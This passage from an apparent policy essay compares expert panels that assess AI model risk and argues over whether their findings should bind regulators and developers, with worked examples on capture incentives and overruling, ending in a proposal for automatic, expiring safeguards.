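The arrangements described so far give experts very different amounts of power.

| Panel | Who has to respond to its finding | How they can avoid following it |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada's Economic Forum | The governor, the legislature and state agencies must use its forecast | Change the law |
| North Carolina's forecasting group | Nobody | Use another number |
| EU scientific panel | The AI Office must process an alert within two weeks | Close the alert |
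| UN scientific panel | Nobody | Ignore the report |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's panel, on the 2025 terms | Both companies, under their contract | Renegotiate, as they did |

The case for binding findings is that the decision usually comes when pressure to release the model makes clear judgment difficult. The developer has finished the model, customers are waiting and a rival may be about to release its own. A government that hopes to lead the world in AI faces some of the same pressure. Committing in advance to act on the panel's finding makes it harder for either to reject an unwelcome result by criticizing the panel's methods afterward.

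Making the panel's findings binding also gives developers more reason to try to capture it. Suppose restrictions would cost a developer $500 million, and the developer could raise the chance of a favorable finding by 10 percentage points by funding or befriending panel members. That influence is worth $50 million to the developer if the finding is binding, but $20 million if the regulator follows the panel's advice only 40 percent of the time and otherwise ignores it.

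Making the panel advisory does not remove the developer's incentive to lobby, because the developer can lobby the regulator instead. Whether an advisory panel is safer than a binding one depends on whether the panel or the regulator is easier to influence. Nine experts with published interests and sealed votes may well be harder to sway than one minister, but they may be easier to sway if half of them hope to work in the industry.

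A regulator that overrules a panel increases the number of correct decisions only if more than half of the findings it reverses are wrong. Suppose a panel judges 100 models and is right about 80 of them, and the regulator reverses 25 of its findings. If the regulator cannot tell which findings are wrong, about 20 of the 25 will have been right, and the number of correct decisions will fall from 80 to about 65. To improve on the panel, the regulator would need to catch at least 13 of its 20 errors. An official might manage this with secret intelligence that the panel lacked, but probably not with only a general sense that the experts were too pessimistic.

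That calculation weights all errors equally, although a missed danger can do far more harm than needless safeguards. So it makes sense to let the regulator add safeguards the panel thought unnecessary, but make it harder to remove those the finding requires.

One workable rule would apply the safeguards automatically when the panel's estimate reaches the preset trigger. A named official could lift them, but only by publishing reasons that address the panel's main evidence, omitting any dangerous details. The regulator could not replace the panel's probability with its own, just as Nevada's governor can't substitute a more convenient revenue forecast. It could still argue openly that the benefits of release outweigh a 12 percent risk, since weighing benefits against risks is a political judgment on which virologists have no special authority.

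The automatic safeguards should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, unless the official confirms them. Otherwise a mistaken or captured panel could hold back a competitor's model indefinitely without anyone taking responsibility. An official who wanted to avoid blame could still let the period run out, so the official should have to sign a decision either way, and their name should be published if they miss the deadline.
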